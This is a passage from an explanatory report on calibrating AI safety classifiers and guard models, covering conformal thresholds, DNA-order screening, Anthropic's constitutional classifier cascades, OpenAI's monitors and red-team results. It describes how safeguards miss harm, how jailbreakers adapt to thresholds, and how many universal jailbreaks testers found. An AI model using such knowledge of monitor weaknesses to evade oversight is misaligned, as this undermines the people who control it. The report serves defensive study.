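A company's email filter has a different problem. If it receives 50,000 emails a day and nearly all are legitimate, a false-positive rate of 1% sends about 500 harmless emails to its security analysts every day. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, therefore limit the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags. They calibrate only on legitimate emails and give each new email with score s the p-value

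p = (1 + number of calibration emails scoring s or higher) / (n + 1)

The filter flags the email if p ≤ α. With n = 2,000 and α = 1%, it flags the email only if at most 19 calibration emails scored at least as high. The inequality is the same as CORA's, except that the loss is a false alarm and the average covers only legitimate emails. Unlike CORA's limit, this one keeps the same meaning when attacks become more common.

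Bista and colleagues compared this with a raw threshold chosen on validation data to give the same 1% rate. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task, and gave only instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Recall is the share of unwanted emails that the filter flags.

| Model | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, raw | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, raw | Recall, conformal |
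|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.887 | 0.564 |

All three models met the limit, but GPT-4o then missed 44% of the unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject it for this job.

For Claude, if 200 of 10,000 emails are unwanted, the conformal threshold avoids about 314 false alarms but misses about 13 more unwanted emails. It is the better choice if a missed email is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. For GPT-4o, the break-even ratio is about two. These figures describe spam more than phishing, because 71% of the unwanted emails in the test were ordinary spam.

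Whether the filter stays within the limit also depends on where the legitimate emails come from. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on emails from one public collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

### Why recalibrating coarse scores changed nothing

Bista and colleagues also tried two standard ways of correcting a classifier's probabilities before choosing the threshold. For Claude and GPT-4o, both gave the same results as the raw threshold.

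Temperature scaling, which Hu used on overconfident moderators, replaces a probability p with

σ(log(p/(1 − p)) / T)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability and T is the fitted temperature. As *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) explains, a T above 1 pushes probabilities towards 0.5 and so reduces overconfidence. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of held-out cases at that score that were positive, without assuming a formula that relates the two. Where this share falls as the score rises, the method averages neighbouring groups until the share no longer falls.

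Claude gave every email one of 11 scores, including 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. Temperature scaling changes these numbers but keeps their order. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores, but it can't separate two emails that both scored 0.85. With either method, a threshold can therefore only go in one of the few gaps between the original scores, and choosing it by the same validation target led to the same gap.

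Coarse scores are only part of the explanation. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change which emails a filter flags if the engineer then resets the threshold to match the same validation rate. It made no difference for BERT either, even though BERT had 1,176 distinct scores. Temperature scaling matters when the threshold is a fixed probability, like the 0.01 in the earlier cost example.

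The coarse scores do explain why the available choices were so poor. Claude's false-positive rate could be 0.8% or 4.0%, with nothing in between. Raising the limit from 1% to 5% didn't change its conformal threshold, and GPT-4o's stayed the same for every limit tested from 0.1% to 1%.

The reason the raw threshold fell in the 4.0% gap is less clear. A rate of 1% on the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should not become 4% on 3,911 similar test emails by chance. Ties may be responsible. If many emails share the cutoff score, flagging everything at or above it flags all of them. The conformal p-value counts ties against flagging, which moves the cutoff to the next gap. A raw threshold that handled ties the same way might have done about as well, and the conformal method's advantage would then be mainly its guarantee.

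Finer scores helped more than recalibration did. Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random. Averaging three answers per email instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall under the conformal limit from 0.285 to 0.732. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases, but three answers cost three times as much as one. Breaking ties at random raised the original GPT-4o filter's recall to 0.800, but 17% of its decisions then depended on the random draw, so it could flag an email one day and pass an identical one the next.

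Guard models that reason in writing before they decide can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one such guard scored 99.8% of cases almost exactly 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### How well calibrated guard models are

To calculate the expected calibration error, engineers sort N predictions into bins by confidence and take the

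sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose a guard makes 60 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

An early audit, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), found that temperature scaling helped more when guards judged answers, while correcting for a guard's bias on an empty input helped more when they judged prompts. Newer measurements show that the error depends heavily on the material. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the average errors for 13 guards over seven benchmarks ranged from 8.75% to 25.77%. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an error of 3.2% on one set of chatbot answers and 26.9% on a set of prompts.

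The error is larger still when a guard is given a new kind of input. *UniGuard* (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which had errors of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and answers. Its errors were 40% to 49% on rules it had not seen in training and on records of what AI agents did, which are the kind of records a phone agent produces.

A temperature fitted on one kind of input transfers only partly to another. *UniGuard* trains a guard on the same case in several formats and penalises confidence that the other formats don't support. The average error on the unfamiliar tests was about 30% without that penalty. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18%, and the penalty reduced it to 8%.

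Hu found that four dedicated guards had an average error of about 13%, compared with 20.5% for general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

### The error that stays free

CORA limits harmful executions but not interruptions, so stopping every action would meet its limit. ConformalGuard limits only false alarms, so a filter that never flags anything would meet its limit while missing every attack. An engineer who needs to limit both harm and false alarms can calibrate a threshold for each on the same risk score. The system allows cases below the harm threshold, blocks cases above the false-alarm threshold, and sends anything in between to a person. If the score separates harmful from harmless cases well enough, the harm threshold is above the false-alarm threshold, and any single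 threshold between them meets both limits.

Otherwise, the amount of human work varies with how well the score ranks cases. Hu tested the ranking by sending a reviewer the half of the items with the least confident decisions. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3% on all items, but it was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B.

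## Screening DNA orders: hazards unlike those used for calibration

Companies that make DNA to order check whether an order codes for a dangerous protein, usually by comparing its sequence with lists of known hazards. Experts review suspicious orders. A missed hazard can be far worse than a false alarm, so *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) limits the share of hazards that get through. The limit assumes new hazards resemble those in the calibration set, but the most worrying hazard may be of a kind nobody has listed.

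### Three scores for one order

The screener uses the ordered sequence and the protein's entry in a public database, which gives its name, source organism, keywords and function. From these it calculates

- how closely the sequence matches known toxins
- the average hazard rating from five language models that read the entry, leaving out the highest and lowest ratings
- how similar the entry's text is to the entries of known toxins.

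A logistic regression combines the three into one harm score between 0 and 1. Its weights can't be negative, so raising any of the three never lowers the score. The screener flags every order that scores at or above the threshold τ.

Hasan tested it on 600 proteins from UniProt, a public protein database. Its curators had tagged 200 of them as toxins.

### Why only hazards count

Far fewer than 1% of real orders are hazardous, so a limit on missed hazards as a share of all orders would be as easy to meet as CORA's limit on all actions. Hasan therefore uses class-conditional calibration, which calculates the miss rate among hazards only. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) describes a similar problem in drug discovery, where a single threshold didn't cover the rarer class often enough and using a separate threshold for each class fixed this.

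### The smallest calibration set that works

The threshold comes from the same conformal risk control formula as CORA's, except that n now counts only hazards. Hasan uses the highest τ that satisfies it. If no calibration hazard scores below τ, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. The last column of the table gives the larger n needed, again with no misses, for 95% confidence that the true miss rate is within the limit.

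| Limit on the miss rate | Hazards needed, on average | Hazards needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 98 hazards, 1/(n + 1) is 1/99, or 1.01%, which is above the 1% limit. No threshold qualifies, so τ drops to zero and the screener flags every order. With 99 hazards, τ rises to the lowest of their scores.

A better formula would not avoid this. Suppose a rule sets the threshold at 0.4 based on 98 hazards. Add an imaginary hazard that scores 0.3, pick one of the 99 at random to be the new order, and apply the rule to the other 98. With probability 1/99, the new order is the imaginary hazard, so the rule sets the threshold at 0.4 again and lets it through. The rule's miss rate is therefore at least 1/99 in this case. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove this for any non-random rule that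 uses only the group's own data, does not depend on the order of the cases and has to work for every distribution. A rule that also uses data from other groups can do better, but it needs an assumption about how the groups relate.

Hasan had 51 to 58 calibration hazards in each test, too few for a 1% limit on the miss rate. At a 5% limit, the formula allows one calibration hazard to score below the threshold τ, so τ is the second-lowest hazard score. The average miss rate is 3.4% to 3.8% if new hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards.

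For a limit of 0.1%, Hasan points to the roughly 6,000 toxins in the full database, which would supply about 1,800 calibration hazards per test. That is enough to guarantee that the miss rate stays within the limit on average. But even if the threshold is set at the lowest of the 1,800 scores, we can be only about 83% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.1%.

### Holding out whole families

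To imitate a new kind of hazard, Hasan removed the toxins of one biological family (a group of related species) at a time and used the remaining hazards for training and calibration. The test set contained the removed toxins and twice as many harmless proteins. Hasan did this for the ten families with at least five toxins in the sample.

This deliberately breaks exchangeability, because the new hazard always comes from a family missing from the calibration set. If that family tends to score lower than the others, the threshold is too high for it, and nothing in the calibration data shows the problem.

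The table gives averages over the ten families at a limit of 5%.

| Scores used | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 0% | 100% |
| Language models | 0% | 1.75% |
| Text similarity | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language models and text similarity | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

With all three scores, the screener caught all 138 test hazards and flagged one of the 276 harmless proteins. Hasan concludes that adding sequence similarity is mildly harmful, but that one protein accounts for the whole difference.

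Hasan also attributes the 100% false-alarm rate of sequence similarity alone to the held-out family. This is doubtful, because the threshold comes from hazards in other families and the false alarms are harmless proteins. Holding out a family affects the threshold and the false-alarm rate only by shortening the list of known toxins. More likely, at least two calibration hazards matched that list no better than harmless proteins do, which could also happen without a held-out family. Hasan used a simple similarity measure as a stand-in for commercial screening, so the result doesn't show how commercial screening performs.

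Hasan reports no results for an ordinary random split, but the formula predicts that about 3.6% of exchangeable hazards, or five of the 138, would score below the threshold and be missed. The false-alarm rate should be about the same as before, because the harmless test proteins are a random sample in either case.

The screen therefore missed fewer hazards from the held-out families than would be expected even without any shift. If the ten tests were independent, a result with no misses would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. The tested families may have been easier to recognise. The other 62 hazards belong to families with fewer than five toxins in the sample, so they could help set thresholds but were never tested. If unusual toxins get the lowest scores, the tests left out the hardest cases. Hasan also excluded proteins tagged as virulence factors from the harmless group, which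 removed many borderline cases and probably made false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice.

### How the held-out family can still affect the scores

A held-out test is fair only if the scores contain no information about the missing family. Both similarity scores compare an order with known toxins, so Hasan recalculated them for each test using only the training hazards. Without this step, the screener would have compared the test hazards with their own relatives.

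The language models can get the information in other ways. Their instructions name some well-known toxins that are also in the database, and Hasan acknowledges that this could help when one of those families is held out. It probably had little effect here, because the examples of highest concern come from bacteria and plants, while all ten tested families are venomous animals.

The keywords are a bigger problem, because a protein counts as a hazard in this study if it has the keyword "toxin", and the language models and the text-similarity score both receive the keyword list. Hasan does not mention removing that keyword. If it was still there, the models could have taken the correct answer from the entry, and the 0% miss rate would be weak evidence that they can catch hazards no curator has tagged. The models may also have learned about all ten families from public text during training, and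 holding out a family doesn't undo that.

A fairer test would remove the keyword and any similar wording, and would use proteins catalogued after the models' training ended.

### What "certified" covers

The certified limit of 5% on missed hazards applies to hazards exchangeable with those in the calibration set. For a held-out family, Hasan adds the total variation distance between calibration and test scores to this limit. Mahrous and Di Pietro use the same kind of correction for a changing environment, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives the general version. Hasan estimated distances of 0.19 to 0.44, which raise the limit to between 24% and 49%.

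Even these limits are not firm, because Hasan estimated the distances by comparing histograms and warns that the result is not an upper bound. The histograms have 50 bins, and the smallest family's test set has only 15 proteins, so chance alone would create a large apparent distance. The estimate is in fact largest for the smallest family and smallest for the largest. The calculation also requires examples from the new family, which a provider doesn't have when a new kind of hazard first arrives.

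The test results can't replace the certificate either. The smallest family has five hazards, and no misses among five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. For the largest family, with 29 hazards, the upper limit is 10%.

### Counting families instead of toxins

More toxins from the same families would improve the estimate for those families but would not show how much a new family might differ. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) address this by giving every calibration group the same total weight, however many cases it contains, and assuming that the groups are exchangeable. With K groups, the smallest usable α is 1/(K + 1), so a 5% limit for a new family requires 19 calibration families and a 0.1% limit requires 999. The nine other families that Hasan could test would support a limit of 10% at best. Smaller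 families could count too, but some families have to be set aside for training.

Thai and Nguyen (2026) found the same obstacle in software that looks for defects in factory products. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* calculates that limiting the false-alarm rate on a new product type to 20% with 95% confidence requires at least 14 types, even if none of them produces a false alarm. A 10% limit requires at least 29 and a 5% limit at least 59. They had three or four types available for this step. In all 960 configurations, their method fell back to a threshold that never raises an alarm, which meets a false-alarm limit but catches no defects. When they counted individual images instead, they had 72 to 191 cases and often found a usable threshold, but its guarantee covered only the mix of known product types.

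Hasan concludes that calibration data is the main obstacle to stricter limits. For new kinds of hazard, that data would have to come from more families.

### Guards that read robot instructions

Guard models built for chatbots face a similar shift when they screen instructions for robots. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested three guards, one of them at two settings, on simulated kitchen tasks requested for harmful reasons. They first set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. They then recalculated the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions.

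The table shows leakage, which here means the guard passed the instruction and the robot completed the task. Each range covers the four guard settings.

| How openly the request states the harm | Chat threshold | 1 of 71 flagged (1.4%) | 2 of 71 flagged (2.8%) | 7 of 71 flagged (9.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 87–95% | 58–90% | 50–73% | 13–62% |
| Stated as a fact | 66–97% | 19–85% | 14–39% | 0–11% |
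| Announced outright | 3–11% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 0% |

Recalibration helped, but when the harm was implied, at least 13% of runs still leaked even though the guards flagged nearly one in ten harmless instructions. Ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain the misses, because human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of these requests.

The thresholds are also uncertain, because the strictest ones depend on the one or two highest-scoring harmless instructions. A threshold set at the highest of 71 scores has an average false-alarm rate of 1.4%, but one in twenty teams setting a threshold this way would get a rate above 4%. For one guard, resampling the data gave a 95% interval of 44% to 98% for leakage on implied harm.

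The harmless instructions also varied. At the 9.9% setting, the guards flagged between 0 and 13 of 51 other harmless instructions that Karne and Balaji wrote to match the harmful ones. The highest count is 25%, well over the calibrated rate. More calibration data would make the thresholds more stable, but it wouldn't improve how the guards rank implied harm.

### Giving more weight to similar cases

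If a team knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can adjust the calibration set to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such cases are in use divided by how common they were in calibration.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration hazards are of type A and 10 are of type B, but the two types are equally common among new orders. Each A hazard gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each B hazard gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. These weights still total 100, but the new hazard's weight must be added. A new B hazard brings the total to 105 and has 5/105, or 4.8%, of the weight, so its limit can't be below 4.8%. Without weights, 100 hazards would allow a limit of 1%.

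The method assumes that the ratio is known. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states that it also assumes the relation between a case's features and its label has not changed. The method also requires calibration cases of every type that occurs in use. If the calibration set comes from a source with no type B hazards, the ratio for B is 0.5/0, and no weighting can make up for the missing examples. A held-out family has the same problem unless its features overlap with those of known families.

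Large ratios make the calibration data less useful even when the team knows the ratios. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of 21, where bounds that scale with the largest ratio are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

Estimating the ratio can also fail without warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, trained a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones and used its output to set the weights. For three of four harm classifiers, the model separated the two sets perfectly, so every calibration case got the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Compressing the inputs to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this on only one kind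 of shift.

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gave more weight to past prompts similar to the current one, but did not consistently outperform simpler methods. All of those methods adapt the threshold during use, like the robot filter of Huriot and colleagues. They require the outcome of each decision as feedback, but a DNA provider may never find out that an order it passed was hazardous.

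### Calibrating for the worst group

Another option is to calculate a threshold for each known group and apply the most cautious one to every case. This works even if a new case's group is unknown. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) uses this approach for software that checks surgical videos, where one group is videos on which experts disagree. The most cautious conformal threshold protects each group only on average over calibration sets, so the paper uses a binomial test for each group to get a high-confidence guarantee.

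Every group then needs enough data of its own. Only three of Hasan's ten families have the 19 hazards required for a 5% limit, and none has the 59 required to meet that limit with 95% confidence. A family with too few hazards gets a threshold of zero. The most cautious threshold applies to all orders, so the screener would flag every one.

Pooling similar groups avoids this. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a method that clusters classes by their scores and calculates one threshold per cluster. The method assumes that classes in the same cluster have similar errors. A class with too few examples to assign to a cluster gets the threshold for the whole calibration set, which may be wrong for that class.

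A worst-group threshold protects a new family only if that family is no harder to recognise than the worst known one. If families are exchangeable, a new family has up to a one in ten chance of being harder than all nine others. Unlabelled orders can't show whether the new family is harder. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that finding such errors takes an audit with labelled cases. A few labelled examples from the new family would also help set its threshold, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method of Lee and colleagues to use them.

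## Two-stage harm classifiers: setting thresholds by a false-alarm budget

Hasan's DNA screener limits missed hazards, however many false alarms result. A chatbot company can more easily limit false alarms instead, because it has plenty of harmless conversations to test on but few harmful ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, decides how many harmless conversations its filters may block, then looks for the thresholds that catch the most known attacks within that limit.

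### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two harm classifiers to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples of each kind. One classifier checks the user's message. The other checks Claude's answer and updates a harm score after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops.

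A long answer therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 0.001% chance of triggering one, the filter would cut off about 1% of harmless answers, so the false-alarm budget has to apply to whole conversations rather than to each token.

A prototype with very strict thresholds refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts (requests written to get around safeguards) within three limits:

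- at most 0.5 percentage points more false alarms than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs
- at most 5% false alarms on single WildChat messages
- at most 5 percentage points more false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

This version's refusal rate on Claude.ai conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, which amounts to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025) describes this increase as not statistically significant. The version also used 23.7% more compute. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

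The false-alarm rate also depends on how many topics the filter covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### A loose gate before a strict check

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the message that prompted it. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than their own rebuild of the first generation. They then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks every exchange and an expensive second stage checks only those that the first one flags. The cost per exchange is

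c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

In the first cascade, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. The final version's first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no compute. It escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, which brings the total down to about 0.055, or an eighth of the earlier figure.

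The probe's threshold can be loose because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so a false alarm does little harm. The second stage refuses only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalates.

The table compares the four designs. A serious attack is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious attacks found by paid testers |
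|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final design needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the rebuilt first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

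The 87% drop in refusals reported in the same post, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations with a filter for chemical weapons only. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filter flagged for refusal during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The rebuilt first generation is a fairer comparison. Its rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

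The refusal rate changed from one set of conversations to another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the budget, but a different mix of users could have pushed them above it.

### Combining two scores

For an escalated exchange, the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier:

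final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means an estimated 50% chance of harm. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the classifier gives only −1, the final score is +0.65. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the exchange would pass in the first case but not in the second. A confident score can therefore outweigh a less confident one, which would not happen if the system required both scores to pass a threshold.

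As with panels of reward models, averaging helps most when the two scores are wrong on different exchanges. Suppose each score has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful exchanges score 5 points higher than harmless ones on average. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the weighted average is 0.505 + 0.495ρ. The next table gives the miss rate when the threshold allows 0.1% false alarms.

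| Scores used | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|
| One score alone | 2.8% |
| Two, error correlation 0.9 | 2.1% |
| Two, error correlation 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Two, independent errors | 0.004% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the larger classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with those of a second, smaller classifier. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well.

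### How the misses add up

A cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that its first stage lets through. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With m₁ = 2% and m₂ = 5%, the two stages together miss 6.9% of harmful inputs. Even if the second stage were perfect, the first would still miss 2%, so the loose first-stage gate is necessary for safety and also uses little compute.

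Correlation between the two stages' misses can lower the cascade's miss rate. Suppose the stages miss 2% and 5% of all harmful exchanges when tested separately. If their misses are independent, the cascade misses 6.9%. If the second stage would also have missed everything the first one does, the cascade misses only 5%. Correlated false alarms are more of a problem for a cascade, because a harmless question about toxins that triggers both stages is refused despite the second check.

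The opposite holds for safeguards that can each stop an exchange on their own, such as Claude's trained refusals and the classifiers around it. If one safeguard misses 2% of harmful exchanges and another misses 5%, together they miss 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 2% if the second also misses everything the first does.

### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce far more wrongful blocks than correct ones. Suppose ten of one million exchanges are harmful and the filter catches nine of them.

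| False-alarm rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 9 | 1.8% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% for half of the blocks to be correct, so a single block is weak evidence that a user means harm.

The false alarms are also unlikely to fall evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If 1% of the million exchanges were about chemistry or biology and all 500 false alarms fell on them, the filter would block 5% of those exchanges, even though its overall false-alarm rate would still be 0.05%. A company that wants to protect researchers needs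 a separate false-alarm budget for scientific conversations.

### OpenAI's published rates

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the topic of a conversation. If the topic is biology or cybersecurity, a reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI set the topic threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. This target limits misses, while Anthropic's budget limits false alarms.

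The table gives recall (the share of target cases that the system flags) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). The GPT-5 figures come from tests that OpenAI first ran for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, biology topic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, dangerous biology, hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity topic | over 90% | not given |
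| GPT-5.3-Codex, dangerous prompts, hard cases | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, dangerous answers, hard cases | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The two GPT-5 recalls come from different sets of examples, so we can't multiply them to estimate that the whole system catches 80% of dangerous biology. The first covers all biology conversations, while the second comes from deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor.

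Precision can't stand in for a false-alarm rate either, because it depends on the mix of test cases. If π is the share of target cases in the test, then

false-alarm rate = recall × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

For the biology topic classifier, this gives 34% if half the test conversations were about biology and 3.8% if a tenth were. The published figures don't include π, so nobody outside the company can compare them with Anthropic's 0.05%.

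OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the model with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These rates include the model's own refusals and come from biology test questions, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's rates for ordinary traffic.

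Astra's first stage combines topic classifiers with classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, read the model's internal activations. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second stage, so the first stage misses less but escalates more. OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, to make their errors less correlated.

### When users adapt to the threshold

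The 4.4% success rate of synthetic attacks against Anthropic's first generation describes a fixed set of attempts, so it is not an upper limit on the share of real attacks that get through. A real user who is blocked can try something else. If every new attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, at least one would succeed 36% of the time in ten attempts and 89% of the time in fifty. One person's attempts are not independent, but the user learns from each refusal and can reuse any method that works. The miss rate for that method may be close to 100%.

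Conformal calibration on known attacks would not solve this, because new attacks are not exchangeable with the old ones. Users who adapt keep only the attempts that score below the threshold. This resembles how selecting answers with a reward model favors those it overrates, except that here people do the searching. Harmless users have much less reason to change what they write, so a false-alarm budget measured on past traffic is more likely to hold.

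A public trial in February 2025 showed that the 4.4% figure was a weak guarantee. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the first-generation system. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a set of forbidden questions. The task was easier than real misuse because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

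### Hours of attack as evidence

Since a miss rate isn't conclusive, companies also use red-teaming, in which they pay people to attack their systems and report how much effort a successful attack takes.

| System | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype (44% of traffic refused) | about 4,700 | no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's first generation, public trial | about 3,700 | one universal jailbreak |
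| Anthropic's cascade starting with a probe | about 1,700 | one serious attack, none universal |
| GPT-5, biology | about 380 | 46 reports, three with practically useful content |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity monitor | 1,375 | six universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AI Security Institute | about 10 | one universal jailbreak |

OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked the content in the three useful GPT-5 reports. The companies used different questions and standards for success, so the rows don't show whose safeguards are better.

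Hours are also a poor measure of effort, as the last two rows show. The institute's specialists needed about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, while the paid testers averaged about 230 hours per universal jailbreak. OpenAI says its more skilled groups succeeded sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report something similar for their two-classifier cascade. No tester in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside it used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal ones.

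Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours is also weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests. If testers find them at a constant rate, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

The comparison between Anthropic's two generations is also uncertain. Testers found 13 serious attacks in the rebuilt first generation and one in the final design, so the rate per query was almost four times as high in the first generation. But given the number of queries each received, a split at least this favourable to the final design would occur about 15% of the time even if both were equally hard to break. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the test questions between the two campaigns.

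OpenAI does not expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks. The UK institute found seven in ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, over four rounds of testing. OpenAI fixed all seven and accepted that others might appear after release. It relies partly on fixing new ones quickly and banning users who keep trying.

Repeated flags are a better basis for a ban than a single block, but the risk of banning a harmless user depends on that user's own false-alarm rate. If false alarms are independent and occur in 0.05% of exchanges, a harmless user has about a one in 50,000 chance of three or more flags in 100 exchanges. For a chemist whose harmless exchanges set off the filter 5% of the time, the chance is 88%.

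## Claude Fable 5: a wide margin at launch, narrowed later

Anthropic tried to make false alarms less disruptive with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. When a harm classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic combined this fallback with a very wide safety margin, so almost every biology question went to the weaker model. In July, Anthropic blocked more cybersecurity requests, and in August and September it loosened the safeguards in both areas.

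### The June launch

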